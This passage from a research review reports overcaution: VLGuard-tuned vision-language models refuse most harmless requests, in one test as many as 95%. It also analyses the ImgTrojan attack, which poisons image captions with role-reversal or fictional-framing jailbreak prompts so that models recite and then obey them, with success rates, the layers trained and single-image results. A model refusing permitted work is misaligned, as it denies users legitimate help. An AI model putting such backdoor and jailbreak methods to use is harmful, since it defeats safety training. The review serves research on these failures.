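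h*(v, q) = h(v, q) + α · [h(q) − h(v₀, q)].

The term in brackets is the step from "request with an empty image" back to "request alone", and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that step to take. The method requires no further training. With a correction computed for each request, the unsafe rate fell from 61.53% to 3.15%, while accuracy on a school science test fell from 68.0% to 66.1%. This is stronger evidence than the plots because changing the states changed the behavior.

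However, adding an image makes some models more likely to refuse. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached a white rectangle to 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky. They tested 17 open models, some with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 22 settings. The blank image made models clearly less likely to refuse in 7 settings and more likely in 10.

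One of the 7 was the cleaned 7B model from Zong and colleagues. Its refusals of harmful requests fell from 61.8% to 29.3%, and its refusals of harmless ones fell from 20.9% to 4.8%. To interpret such changes, Zhang and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory. If H and F are the shares of harmful and harmless requests that a model refuses, and z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve, then

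d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)].

d′ measures how well refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and c measures the threshold for refusing. For this model, d′ was 1.1 with and without the image, while c rose from about 0.25 without it to 1.10 with it. With the image, the model still distinguished the two kinds of request equally well, but it was much less likely to refuse either.

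Filler text as long as the image had little effect on this model, so input length did not cause the drop in refusals. When Zhang and colleagues prevented everything after the image from using information from it, the refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 29.2% to 55.0%, close to the 61.1% with text alone.

Newer models have had more safety training, but *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) tested six frontier models and still found weaker safety for visual input than for text. The gap is small in some models. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 27.4% of the time with images and 26.2% with text, and attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 19% to 20% of the time with either.

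### Restoring refusals with about 3,000 examples

Zong and colleagues built a safety dataset called VLGuard. Its training set has 977 harmful images, each with an instruction and a refusal, and 1,023 harmless images, each with one safe instruction that gets an answer and one unsafe instruction that gets a refusal. GPT-4 wrote these examples, about 3,000 in total. Zong and colleagues either mixed them into LLaVA-1.5's normal training data, of which the 2,000 images made up 0.3%, or used them to fine-tune the finished model along with 5,000 ordinary examples. Fine-tuning the finished 7B model took less than an hour on two A100 GPUs.

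Both methods worked well on the kinds of request that VLGuard covers. The original 7B model answered 87.5% of unsafe instructions about harmless images and 72.6% of instructions about harmful images. Fine-tuning cut these rates to 0.9% and 0.2%. On text-only AdvBench requests with the added line, the rate fell from 78.3% to 13.1%, compared with 69.4% for Vicuna itself. The model learned to refuse privacy-related requests even when Zong and colleagues left that category out of the training data.

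Text-only safety data brought the AdvBench rate down to 8.9%, but the model still answered 85.1% of unsafe instructions about harmless images. Refusals learned from text barely carried over to images, which is consistent with the idea that the model's internal states are in a different region when an image is present.

Lee and colleagues also found that transfer in the other direction was incomplete. When they mixed VLGuard into the training of Llama 2 chat, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 96.2% to 3.1% for requests with images, but only from 54.4% to 44.8% for text requests. Fine-tuning on VLGuard afterwards brought both rates down to 0.7%.

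Because so few examples can restore refusals, the model probably hadn't completely forgotten its safety training. More likely, it kept much of what it needed to recognize harmful requests, as Guo and colleagues later found in text models, but stopped acting on it. But training on VLGuard also taught the model something new, since its backbone had never been trained on images it should refuse.

### Refusing harmless images

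This training can make models refuse harmless requests. When Zong and colleagues fine-tuned a model on VLGuard without ordinary examples, it answered only 41.6% of the safe XSTest questions, down from 91.2%. Adding 5,000 of LLaVA's original examples raised this to 80.8%, and text-only examples from Alpaca worked just as well.

Lee and colleagues had the same problem when they fine-tuned on VLGuard afterwards. Their Llama 2 model refused 73.2% of safe XSTest questions, but the original Llama 2 chat already refused 68.0%. The increase was much larger for the Vicuna version, from 27.3% in the backbone to 92.8%. The Llama 2 model's score on MME, a test of questions with two possible answers, fell from 61.2% to 2.0%. Guessing would score far higher, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers.

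A test with few ordinary questions may miss a model's tendency to refuse harmless ones. After Chen and colleagues added the VLGuard safety dataset to LLaVA-1.5's training, the model refused only 4.5% of VLGuard's harmless questions. On harmless questions from another dataset, SPA-VL, its refusal rate rose from 14.7% to 68.7%.

In 2025, Ding, Li and colleagues found in *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* that newer models were affected too, even when the image was blank. They fine-tuned Qwen2-VL and InternVL2.5 on VLGuard and gave them harmless instructions in three forms.

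| Input | Qwen2-VL, refused | InternVL2.5, refused |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction with a related harmless image | 32.6% | 42.5% |
| Instruction with a white image | 42.2% | 48.7% |
| Instruction alone | 17.6% | 38.0% |

Ding and colleagues concluded that the tuning had made the models overcautious about images. This describes Qwen2-VL well, but InternVL2.5 refused nearly as often without an image, so much of its caution had spread to text. Both models got better at spotting requests that were dangerous only because of the accompanying picture, from under 5% to around 60%, partly by refusing more of everything.

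Ding and colleagues blamed VLGuard's answers, most of which are simple refusals that open with the same apology. They had another model rewrite these answers to explain what was unsafe about each input. After training on the new answers, Qwen2-VL responded properly to 91.2% of the harmless instructions with images instead of 64.4%, but its rate of proper responses to the dangerous ones fell from 62.1% to 23.0%.

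Lee and colleagues averaged the weights of two models, one tuned on VLGuard and the other on ordinary visual conversations, in a ratio of 4 to 6. With the Vicuna backbone, this cut refusals of safe questions from 92.8% to 31.1% and kept attack success rates near 1%. Overrefusal remains a problem for the original VLGuard data. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a test in which tuning on it raised a Qwen3-VL reasoning model's refusals of harmless requests from 21.0% to 95.0%. The newer safety tuning in the same paper raised them from 15.3% to 24.7%.

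Zhang and colleagues' blank-image experiment helps connect these refusals with the earlier failures to refuse. They also ran it on the 7B LLaVA-1.5 that Zong and colleagues had trained with VLGuard mixed in. Adding a white image raised this model's refusal rate from 87.2% to 95.4% on harmful requests and from 56.8% to 71.9% on harmless ones. The same image had lowered both rates in the cleaned model without VLGuard. The two models have the same design and backbone, and their training data differed mainly in VLGuard's 3,000 examples. This suggests that a model learns from training whether to treat an image as a reason to answer or to refuse, and that a very small share of the data can reverse which one it learns.

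## March 2024: jailbreak prompts planted as captions

Tao and colleagues released *ImgTrojan* in March 2024. It used no harmful answers in training, unlike the text backdoors that unlocked harmful answers in 2023. The revised version they published at the NAACL conference in April 2025 added a second model and tests with other attacks.

The clean data came from a public collection of about 10,000 images with descriptions written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI vision-language model. The descriptions averaged 230 tokens. At the highest poison ratio, 1%, all 92 poisoned images got the same jailbreak prompt.

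Tao and colleagues tested two prompts, each with its own poisoned datasets. One is a role reversal, which tells the model to act as the opposite of its usual self. The other is a fictional framing, which has the model answer as a character in an imagined world. Both were popular on a website where people shared jailbreak prompts, and both worked on LLaVA-1.5 as typed text. The original 7B model complied with 21.6% of harmful requests on their own, 48.6% with the role-reversal prompt and 69.2% with the fictional one. (ChatGPT judged these answers and those in the rest of this section, except where another judge is named.)

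### From caption to instruction

For a poisoned pair, the usual caption loss becomes −log p(J | v, d), where v is the trigger image, d is the request to describe it, and J is the jailbreak prompt. Tao and colleagues paired every image with four slightly different versions of d. The model therefore trained on each image four times per epoch and could not learn to associate J with one exact wording of the request.

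The user sends the harmful request only after training, in the second round of a conversation. In the first round, the user uploads the photograph and asks for a description, and the model replies with the jailbreak prompt. A language model predicts its next answer from the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies, so the recited prompt can influence that answer much as one typed by the user would.

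The chance of a harmful answer is then

P(comply) = P(J) · P(comply | J) + [1 − P(J)] · P(comply | no J),

where P(J) is the chance that the model recites the prompt, and the two conditional terms are the chances that it complies after reciting the prompt and after giving some other description. The poisoned examples directly train only P(J). For P(comply | J), the attacker relies on a weakness the model already had, its tendency to obey that jailbreak prompt.

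Tao and colleagues divide the problem in a similar way. They attribute the attack's success to the strength of the typed prompt and how well the image conveys it, and they expected the images to succeed no more often than the typed prompt. This held for the fictional prompt, where the trigger images succeeded 28.1% of the time and the typed prompt 69.2%. But with the role-reversal prompt, the images succeeded 83.5% of the time, compared with 48.6% for the typed version. When Llama Guard 3 judged the same answers, the rates were 44.6% and 39.6%, so most of that gap depends on the judge.

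The poisoning hardly changed captions of other images. Tao and colleagues scored them with BLEU and CIDEr, which measure how closely a caption's wording matches a reference caption. The model poisoned with the role-reversal prompt scored 6.77 on BLEU and 7.13 on CIDEr, and an unpoisoned model scored 6.81 and 6.91. A developer who checked only caption quality would have had no reason to suspect the poisoned model.

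### Asking for a description first

Tao and colleagues also tried sending the harmful request with the trigger image, without asking for a description. The attack success rate fell from 83.5% to 20.3% for the role-reversal prompt and from 28.1% to 0.4% for the fictional one.

These direct rates are about what one would expect without poisoning. The original model complied with 21.6% of plain harmful requests. The unpoisoned reference model, whose caption scores suggest that it had the same caption training on clean data, complied with 8.8%. So when the user skipped the description, the role-reversal image made little difference at most, and the fictional one did not help the attacker.

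One likely reason is that the poisoned pairs taught the model to produce the jailbreak prompt after a request for a description, and a harmful request is worded very differently. Research on unpoisoned models suggests why the wording matters. In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) asked InternVL2, a 76-billion-parameter model, to describe images while they blocked selected connections inside it. The model could still name many of the main objects when the words of its answer had no direct access to the image, because it had already stored a summary of the image in the words of the request, "describe the image". It could not describe the image at all when the request words had no access to it.

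*Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) reports that LLaVA-type models transfer image information to the words of the question in two steps, first general information about the whole image and then information relevant to the question. A model may therefore use different information from the photograph when it answers a harmful request than when it describes the image, and may never retrieve the planted text.

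The direct test is also harder because the model would have to recall the jailbreak prompt and act on it without writing it down. Text models are poor at similar tasks. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) tested four models, the largest of them GPT-4o, after fine-tuning them on invented facts. The models recalled each fact perfectly and could combine the facts when they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance without writing.

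*Physics of Language Models* (2026) found that this ability was only beginning to appear in models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. They answered about half of a set of very simple two-step questions, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text. LLaVA-1.5 7B is slightly smaller than those models. This is only an analogy, because obeying an instruction is different from combining facts, but in both cases the second step needs the result of the first. When the model recites the prompt, it puts that result in the conversation.

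The 13B version of LLaVA-1.5 fits this account less well. With nine poisoned images, its compliance rates for the role-reversal prompt were 27.3% when it described the image first and 9.1% when asked directly, but for the fictional prompt they were 22.2% and 21.4%. The original 13B model complied with only about 6% to 11% of plain requests, depending on the version of the paper, so the fictional poison seems to have had some effect even when the model did not recite the prompt. The larger model may have been able to act on a prompt it had not written out, or training may have weakened its refusals generally. Sending the same requests with an ordinary photograph would help distinguish these explanations.

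Asking for a description takes the attacker very little effort, but it makes the attack easier to detect because a filter on the model's output could examine the entire jailbreak prompt.

### Which layers had to be trained

Tao and colleagues repeated the poisoning at the 1% ratio while training only part of the 7B model, to find out where the link between photograph and prompt forms. They trained the projector alone and then three groups of four layers in the 32-layer language backbone.

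| Weights trained | Role reversal, description first | Role reversal, direct | Fictional, description first | Fictional, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projector and whole backbone | 83.5% | 20.3% | 28.1% | 0.4% |
| Projector only | 22.3% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
| First four layers | 44.7% | 17.3% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| Middle four layers | 65.2% | 5.4% | 62.7% | 5.1% |
| Last four layers | 44.9% | 17.1% | 31.6% | 15.6% |

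Training the projector alone left the rates close to those of unpoisoned models. Tao and colleagues concluded that the backdoor is probably in the backbone, toward the middle and end. The results for the middle layers are fairly convincing, since no other group of four layers exceeded 45% with either prompt. The evidence for the last layers is weaker, since their rates were higher than those of the first four with the fictional prompt but not with the role reversal.

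Training four middle layers worked more than twice as well for the fictional prompt as training the whole backbone. This is odd, because more trainable weights should not hurt this much if the only difficulty were learning the link. Perhaps training the whole backbone on captions also made the model worse at following the fictional prompt, while training four layers mostly preserved that ability. The middle-layer rate of 62.7% is close to the typed prompt's 69.2% on the original model.

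The middle layers are a plausible place for such a link to form. Kaduri and colleagues found that InternVL2 described images almost as well as usual when the image could influence the text only in a middle section of about a quarter of its layers. They saw a similar pattern in LLaVA-1.5 7B. A small change to these layers could therefore have a large effect on what the model writes about a picture.

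Projectors can still hold a backdoor, despite the weak result for the projector here. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained only the projector of the same 7B model on 3,000 examples, 10% or 15% of them poisoned. In captioning tests of six attacks, the model produced a short planted phrase for 82% to 100% of images containing the trigger.

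Their task was easier in several ways. They used at least 300 poisoned examples, compared with 92 in *ImgTrojan*, and the model had to learn a five-word phrase instead of a whole jailbreak prompt. They also counted producing the phrase as success. In *ImgTrojan*, the model had to output the prompt and then follow it, and the attack success rate measures only the final answer. A low rate for the projector could mean that the model never learned to output the prompt, or that it did but still refused.

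Yang and colleagues also trained the full model and tested a backdoor planted only in the vision encoder. These attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time. A backdoor's location seems to depend heavily on which weights the trainer allows to change. Even within the projector, the backdoor was not fully separate from normal learning. Removing a few directions of weight change eliminated it, but a model that kept only those directions rarely produced the phrase.

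The layer experiment therefore shows where training is enough to create the link, but not where the link is stored when all the layers can change, as they could in the main attack. The same distinction appears in research on factual knowledge. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that experimenters could change a fact by editing layers where it did not seem to be stored, apparently because a change in one layer can override information in another.

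The link may also be spread along a path through the network. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces a backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter text model that switches from English to French after a nine-token trigger. Attention heads in the first 10% to 20% of the layers combine the trigger's tokens into a signal, the middle layers carry it, and the last layer turns it into French. If a trigger image works similarly, no single block of layers contains the whole backdoor. Restoring a fully poisoned model's original weights a few layers at a time would show more directly which layers the backdoor depends on.

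### The attack on Qwen-VL-Chat

In the revised paper, Tao and colleagues tried the same attack on Qwen-VL-Chat, which also has a backbone of about 7 billion parameters but had received safety training based on human feedback. They again poisoned 1% of the captions and kept the vision encoder frozen. For each jailbreak prompt, they compiled a separate set of harmful requests, all of which the model answered when the prompt was typed. The typed prompts therefore had a 100% success rate by design, so any lower rate with the trigger images would come from the poisoning method.

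The attack usually failed on this model, even with requests chosen to suit the prompts. Asking for a description of the trigger image first helped here too, raising the success rate from 12.4% to 30.1% with the fictional prompt and from 8.1% to 23.1% with the role reversal. Without a description, the rates were about the same as the 11.3% for harmful requests with no poisoning.

Tao and colleagues suggest that the chat format may be responsible. Qwen-VL-Chat separates speakers' turns with special markers, which could help it distinguish a jailbreak prompt that the user typed as an instruction from one that it produced earlier in the conversation. LLaVA-1.5 follows Vicuna in labeling the speakers with ordinary words, which may give a weaker signal.

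They did not test this hypothesis, and the same figures would result if Qwen-VL-Chat had learned to recite the prompts less reliably. The results also don't separate the effect of the chat format from that of the model's stronger safety training. An experimenter could test the hypothesis by inserting the exact prompt into the unpoisoned model's own turn and measuring how far the success rate falls below 100%. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that newer language models identify the speaker more by the text's style than by such markers, so the markers alone may not have given Qwen-VL-Chat much protection.

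### Other jailbreaks against the poisoned models

Tao and colleagues tested whether the poison had destroyed LLaVA's refusals generally, which should have made the poisoned models easier to jailbreak by any method. They used the 7B models with the 1% poison ratio. The table gives the success rates of the two typed prompts on these models and the original model.

| Typed prompt | Original model | Poisoned with role reversal | Poisoned with fictional framing |
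|---|---|---|---|
| Role reversal | 48.6% | 81.2% | 14.0% |
| Fictional framing | 69.2% | 12.2% | 22.4% |

In each poisoned model, the prompt used for poisoning worked better than the other one. Tao and colleagues say the other prompt's success rate stayed at its unpoisoned level, but by their own figures it fell steeply from its level on the original model, from 69.2% to 12.2% in one case and from 48.6% to 14.0% in the other. Only the role reversal prompt became more effective when used for poisoning, as the fictional prompt became less effective even on the model poisoned with it.

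Caption training itself may explain the drops. Training on thousands of picture descriptions could make a model less inclined to follow an elaborate typed instruction, and the unpoisoned reference model's low rate of 8.8% on plain requests is some evidence for this. The best comparison would be with a model trained on the clean captions and given the same typed prompts.

These tests also help explain why the role-reversal images worked so much better than the fictional ones. Each poisoned model responded about as strongly to its trigger images as to the typed prompt. For the role reversal, the rates were 83.5% with images and 81.2% with the typed prompt, and for the fictional framing they were 28.1% and 22.4%. If the same judge scored both tests, almost none of the prompts' effect was lost when images replaced the text. The difference between 83.5% and 28.1% would then come mostly from P(comply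 | J), the probability that the model obeys each prompt after training.

Results for attacks through other images are less reliable because Tao and colleagues had few images to test. When they presented the jailbreak prompts as pictures of text, the model poisoned with the role-reversal prompt complied with that prompt 100% of the time and with the fictional one 40% of the time. The other poisoned model complied 0% of the time with the role-reversal prompt and 50% with the fictional one. An adversarial image succeeded 20% of the time on both poisoned models, the same rate as on the original model.

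In *ImgTrojan*, safety behavior therefore fails mostly after the model recites a planted jailbreak prompt. The clearest example is the model poisoned through its middle layers, which complied with about 5% of direct requests but more than 60% once it had recited either prompt. A developer who tested it with a few plain harmful requests would find little wrong, even if one of them included the trigger image.

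The attack also depends on the model obeying the planted prompt. If safety training made LLaVA-1.5 ignore the same prompt when typed, the photograph would probably be much less useful too. Attackers can avoid this dependence by planting harmful completions instead, as researchers did with newer models in 2025.

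## How few poisoned images the 2024 experiments needed

Most of the *ImgTrojan* results so far came from models trained with 92 poisoned captions, but the paper's title claims that one image is enough. Tao and colleagues report that a single poisoned image among about 10,000 raised the attack success rate by 51.2 percentage points. That figure comes from one jailbreak prompt, one model and probably five answers.

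### Results for 92, 9, 5 and 1 images

Tao and colleagues made eight poisoned versions of their 9,198-image training set, one for each combination of the two jailbreak prompts and four poison counts (92, 9, 5 and 1 images). They picked the images to poison at random and fine-tuned the 7B LLaVA-1.5 separately on each version. Each image appeared with four wordings of the request, so one poisoned image accounted for four of the 36,792 training examples in each epoch.

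The table shows attack success rates, as judged by ChatGPT, when the user first asks for a description of the trigger image. It also shows BLEU and CIDEr scores for captions of other images. The last row describes a single model trained on clean captions, so its figures appear twice.

| Poisoned images | Poison ratio | Role reversal, success | Fictional, success | Role reversal, BLEU / CIDEr | Fictional, BLEU / CIDEr |
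|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 1.0% | 83.5% | 28.1% | 6.77 / 7.13 | 6.47 / 5.67 |
| 9 | 0.098% | 61.4% | 0.0% | 6.58 / 7.61 | 6.55 / 5.47 |
| 5 | 0.054% | 62.5% | 8.3% | 6.47 / 6.12 | 6.38 / 5.86 |
| 1 | 0.011% | 60.0% | 0.0% | 6.64 / 7.72 | 6.57 / 7.02 |
| 0 | 0% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 6.81 / 6.91 | 6.81 / 6.91 |

With the role-reversal prompt, the success rate dropped by about 22 percentage points as the number of poisoned images fell from 92 to 9, then hardly changed with fewer images. With the fictional prompt, it dropped to zero at nine images but was 8.3% at five. With a single poisoned image, the success rate was 60.0% when the role-reversal prompt replaced the caption and 0.0% when the fictional prompt did.

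When the prompts were typed into the original model, the fictional one worked better, which would have suggested the opposite ranking. Tao and colleagues say only that the fictional prompt's characteristics may have limited the attack. They don't report how often each model recited its planted caption. With nine images or fewer, the model may not have learned to recite the fictional prompt, or it may have recited it without following it.

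Other image attacks on the original 7B model did much worse than the role-reversal photographs. A picture of the written-out prompt succeeded 20.2% of the time for the role reversal and 18.6% for the fictional framing. An adversarial image succeeded 20.0% of the time. The photographs for the fictional framing beat these attacks only when there were 92 of them.

The captioning scores show no trend as the number of poisoned images increases. CIDEr varies from 5.47 to 7.72 among the poisoned models, and a model trained with one poisoned image scored highest. This variation looks like ordinary training noise. Tao and colleagues also asked each model 1,000 questions about pictures from a standard test, VQAv2. The poisoned models scored between 44.0% and 45.8%, the model trained on clean captions scored 43.9%, and the original LLaVA-1.5 scored 48.3%. Caption training lowered the score by about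 four points, with no measurable further drop from the poison.

The poison ratios in the table are the four counts divided by 9,198. A misprint in the revised paper makes them 100 times too small. The March 2024 version labels them correctly, so Tao and colleagues introduced the misprint when they revised the paper.

### Where the 51.2 points come from

With one poisoned image, the success rate was 60.0%, which is 51.2 points higher than the 8.8% for the model trained on clean captions. The original LLaVA-1.5, which anyone could download, complied with 21.6% of plain harmful requests, so the gain over that model was 38.4 points.

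Tao and colleagues use the other baseline for their strongest result. The 61.9-point margin they report for 92 images is 83.5 minus 21.6. With the baseline they used for one image, the margin would have been 74.7 points. A reader who compares 61.9 with the 51.2-point margin for one image will therefore underestimate how much the extra 91 images added.

The model trained on clean captions is the better baseline for measuring what the poison added, because its training was otherwise the same. For judging how much more dangerous the poisoned model is than what an attacker could already download, the original model is the better baseline.

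However, the 8.8% may be low partly because caption training made the model worse at following instructions. If so, part of the 51.2-point difference reflects that weakness rather than better refusals.

Tao and colleagues give no success rate for a poisoned model shown an ordinary photograph, but the fictional prompt provides some indirect evidence about the trigger's effect. A model fine-tuned on the same clean data with one fictional caption complied with none of the requests, so fine-tuning on this dataset did not by itself make the model compliant. *BackdoorVLM*, a later benchmark, tested an adapted version of the attack at a poison ratio of about 1% and reported success rates of 99.7% with the trigger image and 0.0% without it.

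### Two judges, opposite trends

In the revised paper, Tao and colleagues check ChatGPT's labels against those of an open model, Llama Guard 3, on answers from the same experiments.

| Poisoned images | Role reversal, ChatGPT | Role reversal, Llama Guard 3 | Fictional, ChatGPT | Fictional, Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 83.5% | 44.6% | 28.1% | 23.0% |
| 9 | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
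| 5 | 62.5% | 68.0% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 80.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For the role-reversal prompt, reducing the number of poisoned images from 92 to 1 lowers the success rate from 83.5% to 60.0% by ChatGPT's labels but raises it from 44.6% to 80.0% by Llama Guard's. Tao and colleagues conclude that higher poison ratios produce higher success rates, but for this prompt that is true only with ChatGPT as the judge. For the fictional prompt, both judges labeled far more answers harmful at 92 images than at any other count.

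The choice of judge also affects how large the single-image effect on plain requests looks: it is the weakest result in the experiment by ChatGPT's labels but the strongest by Llama Guard's. Llama Guard labeled only 0.9% of the original model's answers to these requests as harmful, so by its labels one image raised the rate by 79.1 points, about twice the 38.4 points that ChatGPT's labels give.

Tao and colleagues describe the judges' agreement as relatively high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75 across the main 7B experiments, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But the judges agreed far less on the role-reversal model with 92 images. Their rates there differ by 38.9 points, so they must have labeled at least 38.9% of the answers differently. Two judges labeling at random with the same average rate, about 64%, would disagree on 2 × 0.64 × 0.36, or roughly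 46%, of the answers. Alpha for this experiment is therefore at most about 1 − 0.389/0.46, or 0.16. The overall alpha can be higher because the judges agreed that nearly all the answers in several of the fictional experiments were safe.

One reason to prefer ChatGPT's labels is that Tao and colleagues found that 91% of a random sample matched human judgment. If that accuracy also held for the role-reversal model with 92 images, Llama Guard must have mislabeled at least about 30% of that model's answers. However, ChatGPT also labeled far more of the original model's answers to plain requests as harmful than Llama Guard did, which suggests that it may label too many answers harmful. People would have to label the disputed answers to settle which judge was more accurate.

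### How many answers each rate represents

Tao and colleagues do not state, in the paper or in the instructions for their code, how many harmful requests they sent with each trigger image. It was probably five, judging by the published rates. Five requests per image would give 460, 45, 25 and 5 answers for the four poison counts. Llama Guard's rates for the role reversal correspond exactly to 205 of 460, 27 of 45, 17 of 25 and 4 of 5. Its rates for the fictional prompt and for the 13B model also fit these totals.

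Ten requests per image would produce the same percentages only if all eight nonzero counts were even, which has a chance of about 1 in 256. ChatGPT's rates also fit five requests if a few answers lack a label. For example, 61.4% is 27 of 44, and no whole number out of 45 rounds to it. The headline rate of 60.0% therefore probably represents three harmful answers out of five, although this is inferred from rounded percentages.

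Five answers say very little about the underlying rate. An exact 95% interval for 3 successes in 5 runs from the rate p at which 3 or more successes would have a probability of 2.5% to the rate at which 3 or fewer would:

P(X ≥ 3 | p = 0.147) = 0.025 and P(X ≤ 3 | p = 0.947) = 0.025,

where X is the number of successes in five independent trials. The interval is roughly 15% to 95%. The familiar formula, 0.6 ± 1.96 · √(0.6 · 0.4 / 5), gives 17% to 103%, which includes impossible values. For 0 successes in 5, the familiar formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the experiment had proved that the attack never works, while the exact interval goes up to 52%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against that formula for this reason. It relies on the central limit theorem, which assumes many independent samples, and evaluations of language models often have few samples and related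 questions.

The next table gives the inferred counts and exact intervals for the role-reversal prompt.

| Poisoned images | ChatGPT, harmful answers | 95% interval | Llama Guard 3, harmful answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 384 of 460 | 80% to 87% | 205 of 460 | 40% to 49% |
| 9 | 27 of 44 | 45% to 76% | 27 of 45 | 44% to 74% |
| 5 | 15 of 24 | 41% to 81% | 17 of 25 | 46% to 85% |
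| 1 | 3 of 5 | 15% to 95% | 4 of 5 | 28% to 99% |

The opposite trends are much less puzzling with so few answers. If the true success rate for a single image were still 83.5%, ChatGPT would rate three or fewer of the five answers harmful about 19% of the time. If the rate were still Llama Guard's 44.6%, Llama Guard would rate four or more harmful about 13% of the time. Neither single-image result is good evidence that the attack became weaker or stronger with less poison. The drop in ChatGPT's figure between 92 and 9 images is too large to be explained by a small number of answers, but the two models were trained separately, so training noise could account for some of it.

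The same arithmetic can test whether the single poisoned image had any effect. At the original model's rate of 21.6%, three or more of five answers would be harmful by chance about 7% of the time. At the 8.8% rate of the model trained on clean captions, this would happen about 0.6% of the time. Llama Guard labeled four of the five answers harmful, which would be extremely unlikely by chance at a rate of 0.9%. The image therefore probably affected this model, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

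These intervals are still too narrow because they treat the answers as independent. All five answers in the single-image test came from the same trained model and the same photograph, and probably followed the same recited prompt. If Tao and colleagues reused the same five requests for every photograph, the 460 answers would cover only five different requests. The original 7B model's rates mostly fit a total of 111 requests, so the pool was probably much larger than the number of requests used with each photograph.

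Tao and colleagues warn that they used few images to test other image attacks on the poisoned models. The same caution applies to an experiment with one trigger image and to the adversarial image they used as a baseline, whose 20.0% result could be one harmful answer out of five.

### Nine images in the 13B model

Tao and colleagues trained the larger LLaVA-1.5 model (13B) with nine poisoned images, about 0.1% of the data. They did not report results for this model with five images or one.

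| Model and judge | Role reversal, 9 images | Fictional, 9 images | Original model, plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, ChatGPT | 61.4% | 0.0% | 21.6% |
| 7B, Llama Guard 3 | 60.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| 13B, ChatGPT | 27.3% | 22.2% | 10.6% |
| 13B, Llama Guard 3 | 8.9% | 15.6% | 0.0% |

The role-reversal attack was much weaker on the 13B model than on the 7B model. The fictional attack failed completely on the 7B model but worked on the 13B model, where it was the more effective of the two by Llama Guard's labels. An attacker could not have relied on tests of the two prompts on the 7B model to predict how well they would work on the 13B model.

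The weak role-reversal result is odd because typing the same prompt into the original 13B model succeeded 85.7% of the time by ChatGPT's labels and 97.4% by Llama Guard's. On the 7B model, the trigger images worked at least as well as the typed prompt at every poison count. Nine images may have been too few to make the larger model reproduce the prompt reliably, or the model may have given less weight to instructions in its own earlier reply. Tao and colleagues observe that success rates vary less between prompts in the larger model, but with one experiment per prompt this could easily be chance.

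If we infer the sample size in the same way, ChatGPT labeled 12 of 44 answers from the 13B model harmful for the role reversal and 10 of 45 for the fictional prompt, while Llama Guard labeled 4 of 45 and 7 of 45 harmful. By ChatGPT's labels, the rate of harmful answers was 16.7 points higher for the role reversal and 11.6 points higher for the fictional prompt than for plain requests to the original model. There is no 13B model trained on clean captions for comparison, so some of that increase might come from the extra fine-tuning alone.

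### Selected requests, LoRA and single training runs

Tao and colleagues collected harmful requests from online forums and existing datasets and tried them on an unpoisoned vision-language model. They kept a request only if at least one of the baseline attacks got the model to answer it, so the requests were not a random sample of things a model ought to refuse. They also shortened the requests by removing openings such as "How to".

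This selection removes the requests that the model refused most firmly. A success rate of 60% therefore applies only to requests that some other method could already get the model to answer, and the rate for harmful requests in general would probably be lower. If the filter had discarded half of the original requests and the poisoned model refused all of those, the rate over the full collection would be 30%. Tao and colleagues do not say how many requests they discarded.

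The filter selected requests on which a baseline had succeeded, which inflates the baselines' success rates too, possibly by more than it inflates the poisoned photographs' rate. It therefore doesn't necessarily favor the poisoned photographs, and the comparison between attacks may be more reliable than the percentages themselves.

The training method is another reason for caution. Tao and colleagues used LoRA to save computing power and acknowledge that it may not capture the full effects of larger-scale fine-tuning. If models trained with LoRA learn a few unusual captions as readily as they learned the harmful samples in Zong and colleagues' experiments, the results may exaggerate the effect of a single poisoned image. *BackdoorVLM* later showed that a related attack works with full fine-tuning, but the benchmark used about 200 poisoned examples and didn't test whether one is enough.

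The attack probably also benefited from coming late in training. Tao and colleagues describe poisoning a model right after its first training stage as a separate and potentially harder experiment, which suggests that the LLaVA-1.5 models they poisoned in their main experiments were already fully trained.

The largest gap is the lack of repeat runs. Tao and colleagues report one result for each combination of prompt and poison count, without averaging over random seeds or different choices of images. The single-image result for the role-reversal prompt therefore comes from one photograph in one trained model. Sending that model a thousand more requests would give a precise success rate for that photograph, but would not show whether another photograph, or the same one in a different training run, would work as well.

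The two versions of the paper give a rough idea of how much the measurements can vary. In March 2024 Tao and colleagues reported that the typed role-reversal prompt succeeded 97.2% of the time on the original 13B model, with no poisoning or additional training. In the revised paper the figure is 85.7%, or 11.5 points lower, also based on ChatGPT's labels. The rate for plain requests to the same model nearly doubled. Tao and colleagues do not explain these changes, which could come from new answers, new labels or a different set of requests.

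### What nine or fewer images achieved

The evidence that a few poisoned images are enough looks stronger when the three smallest role-reversal experiments are taken together. Tao and colleagues trained separate models with 9, 5 and 1 poisoned images, and each judge labeled at least 60% of each model's answers harmful. Using the inferred counts, the combined totals are 45 of 73 (62%) for ChatGPT and 48 of 75 (64%) for Llama Guard. These experiments are the closest the paper comes to repeat runs, and three successes are hard to attribute to a lucky choice of image. The fictional prompt produced only one or two harmful answers in about 75, so the difference between the prompts is also well supported below ten images.

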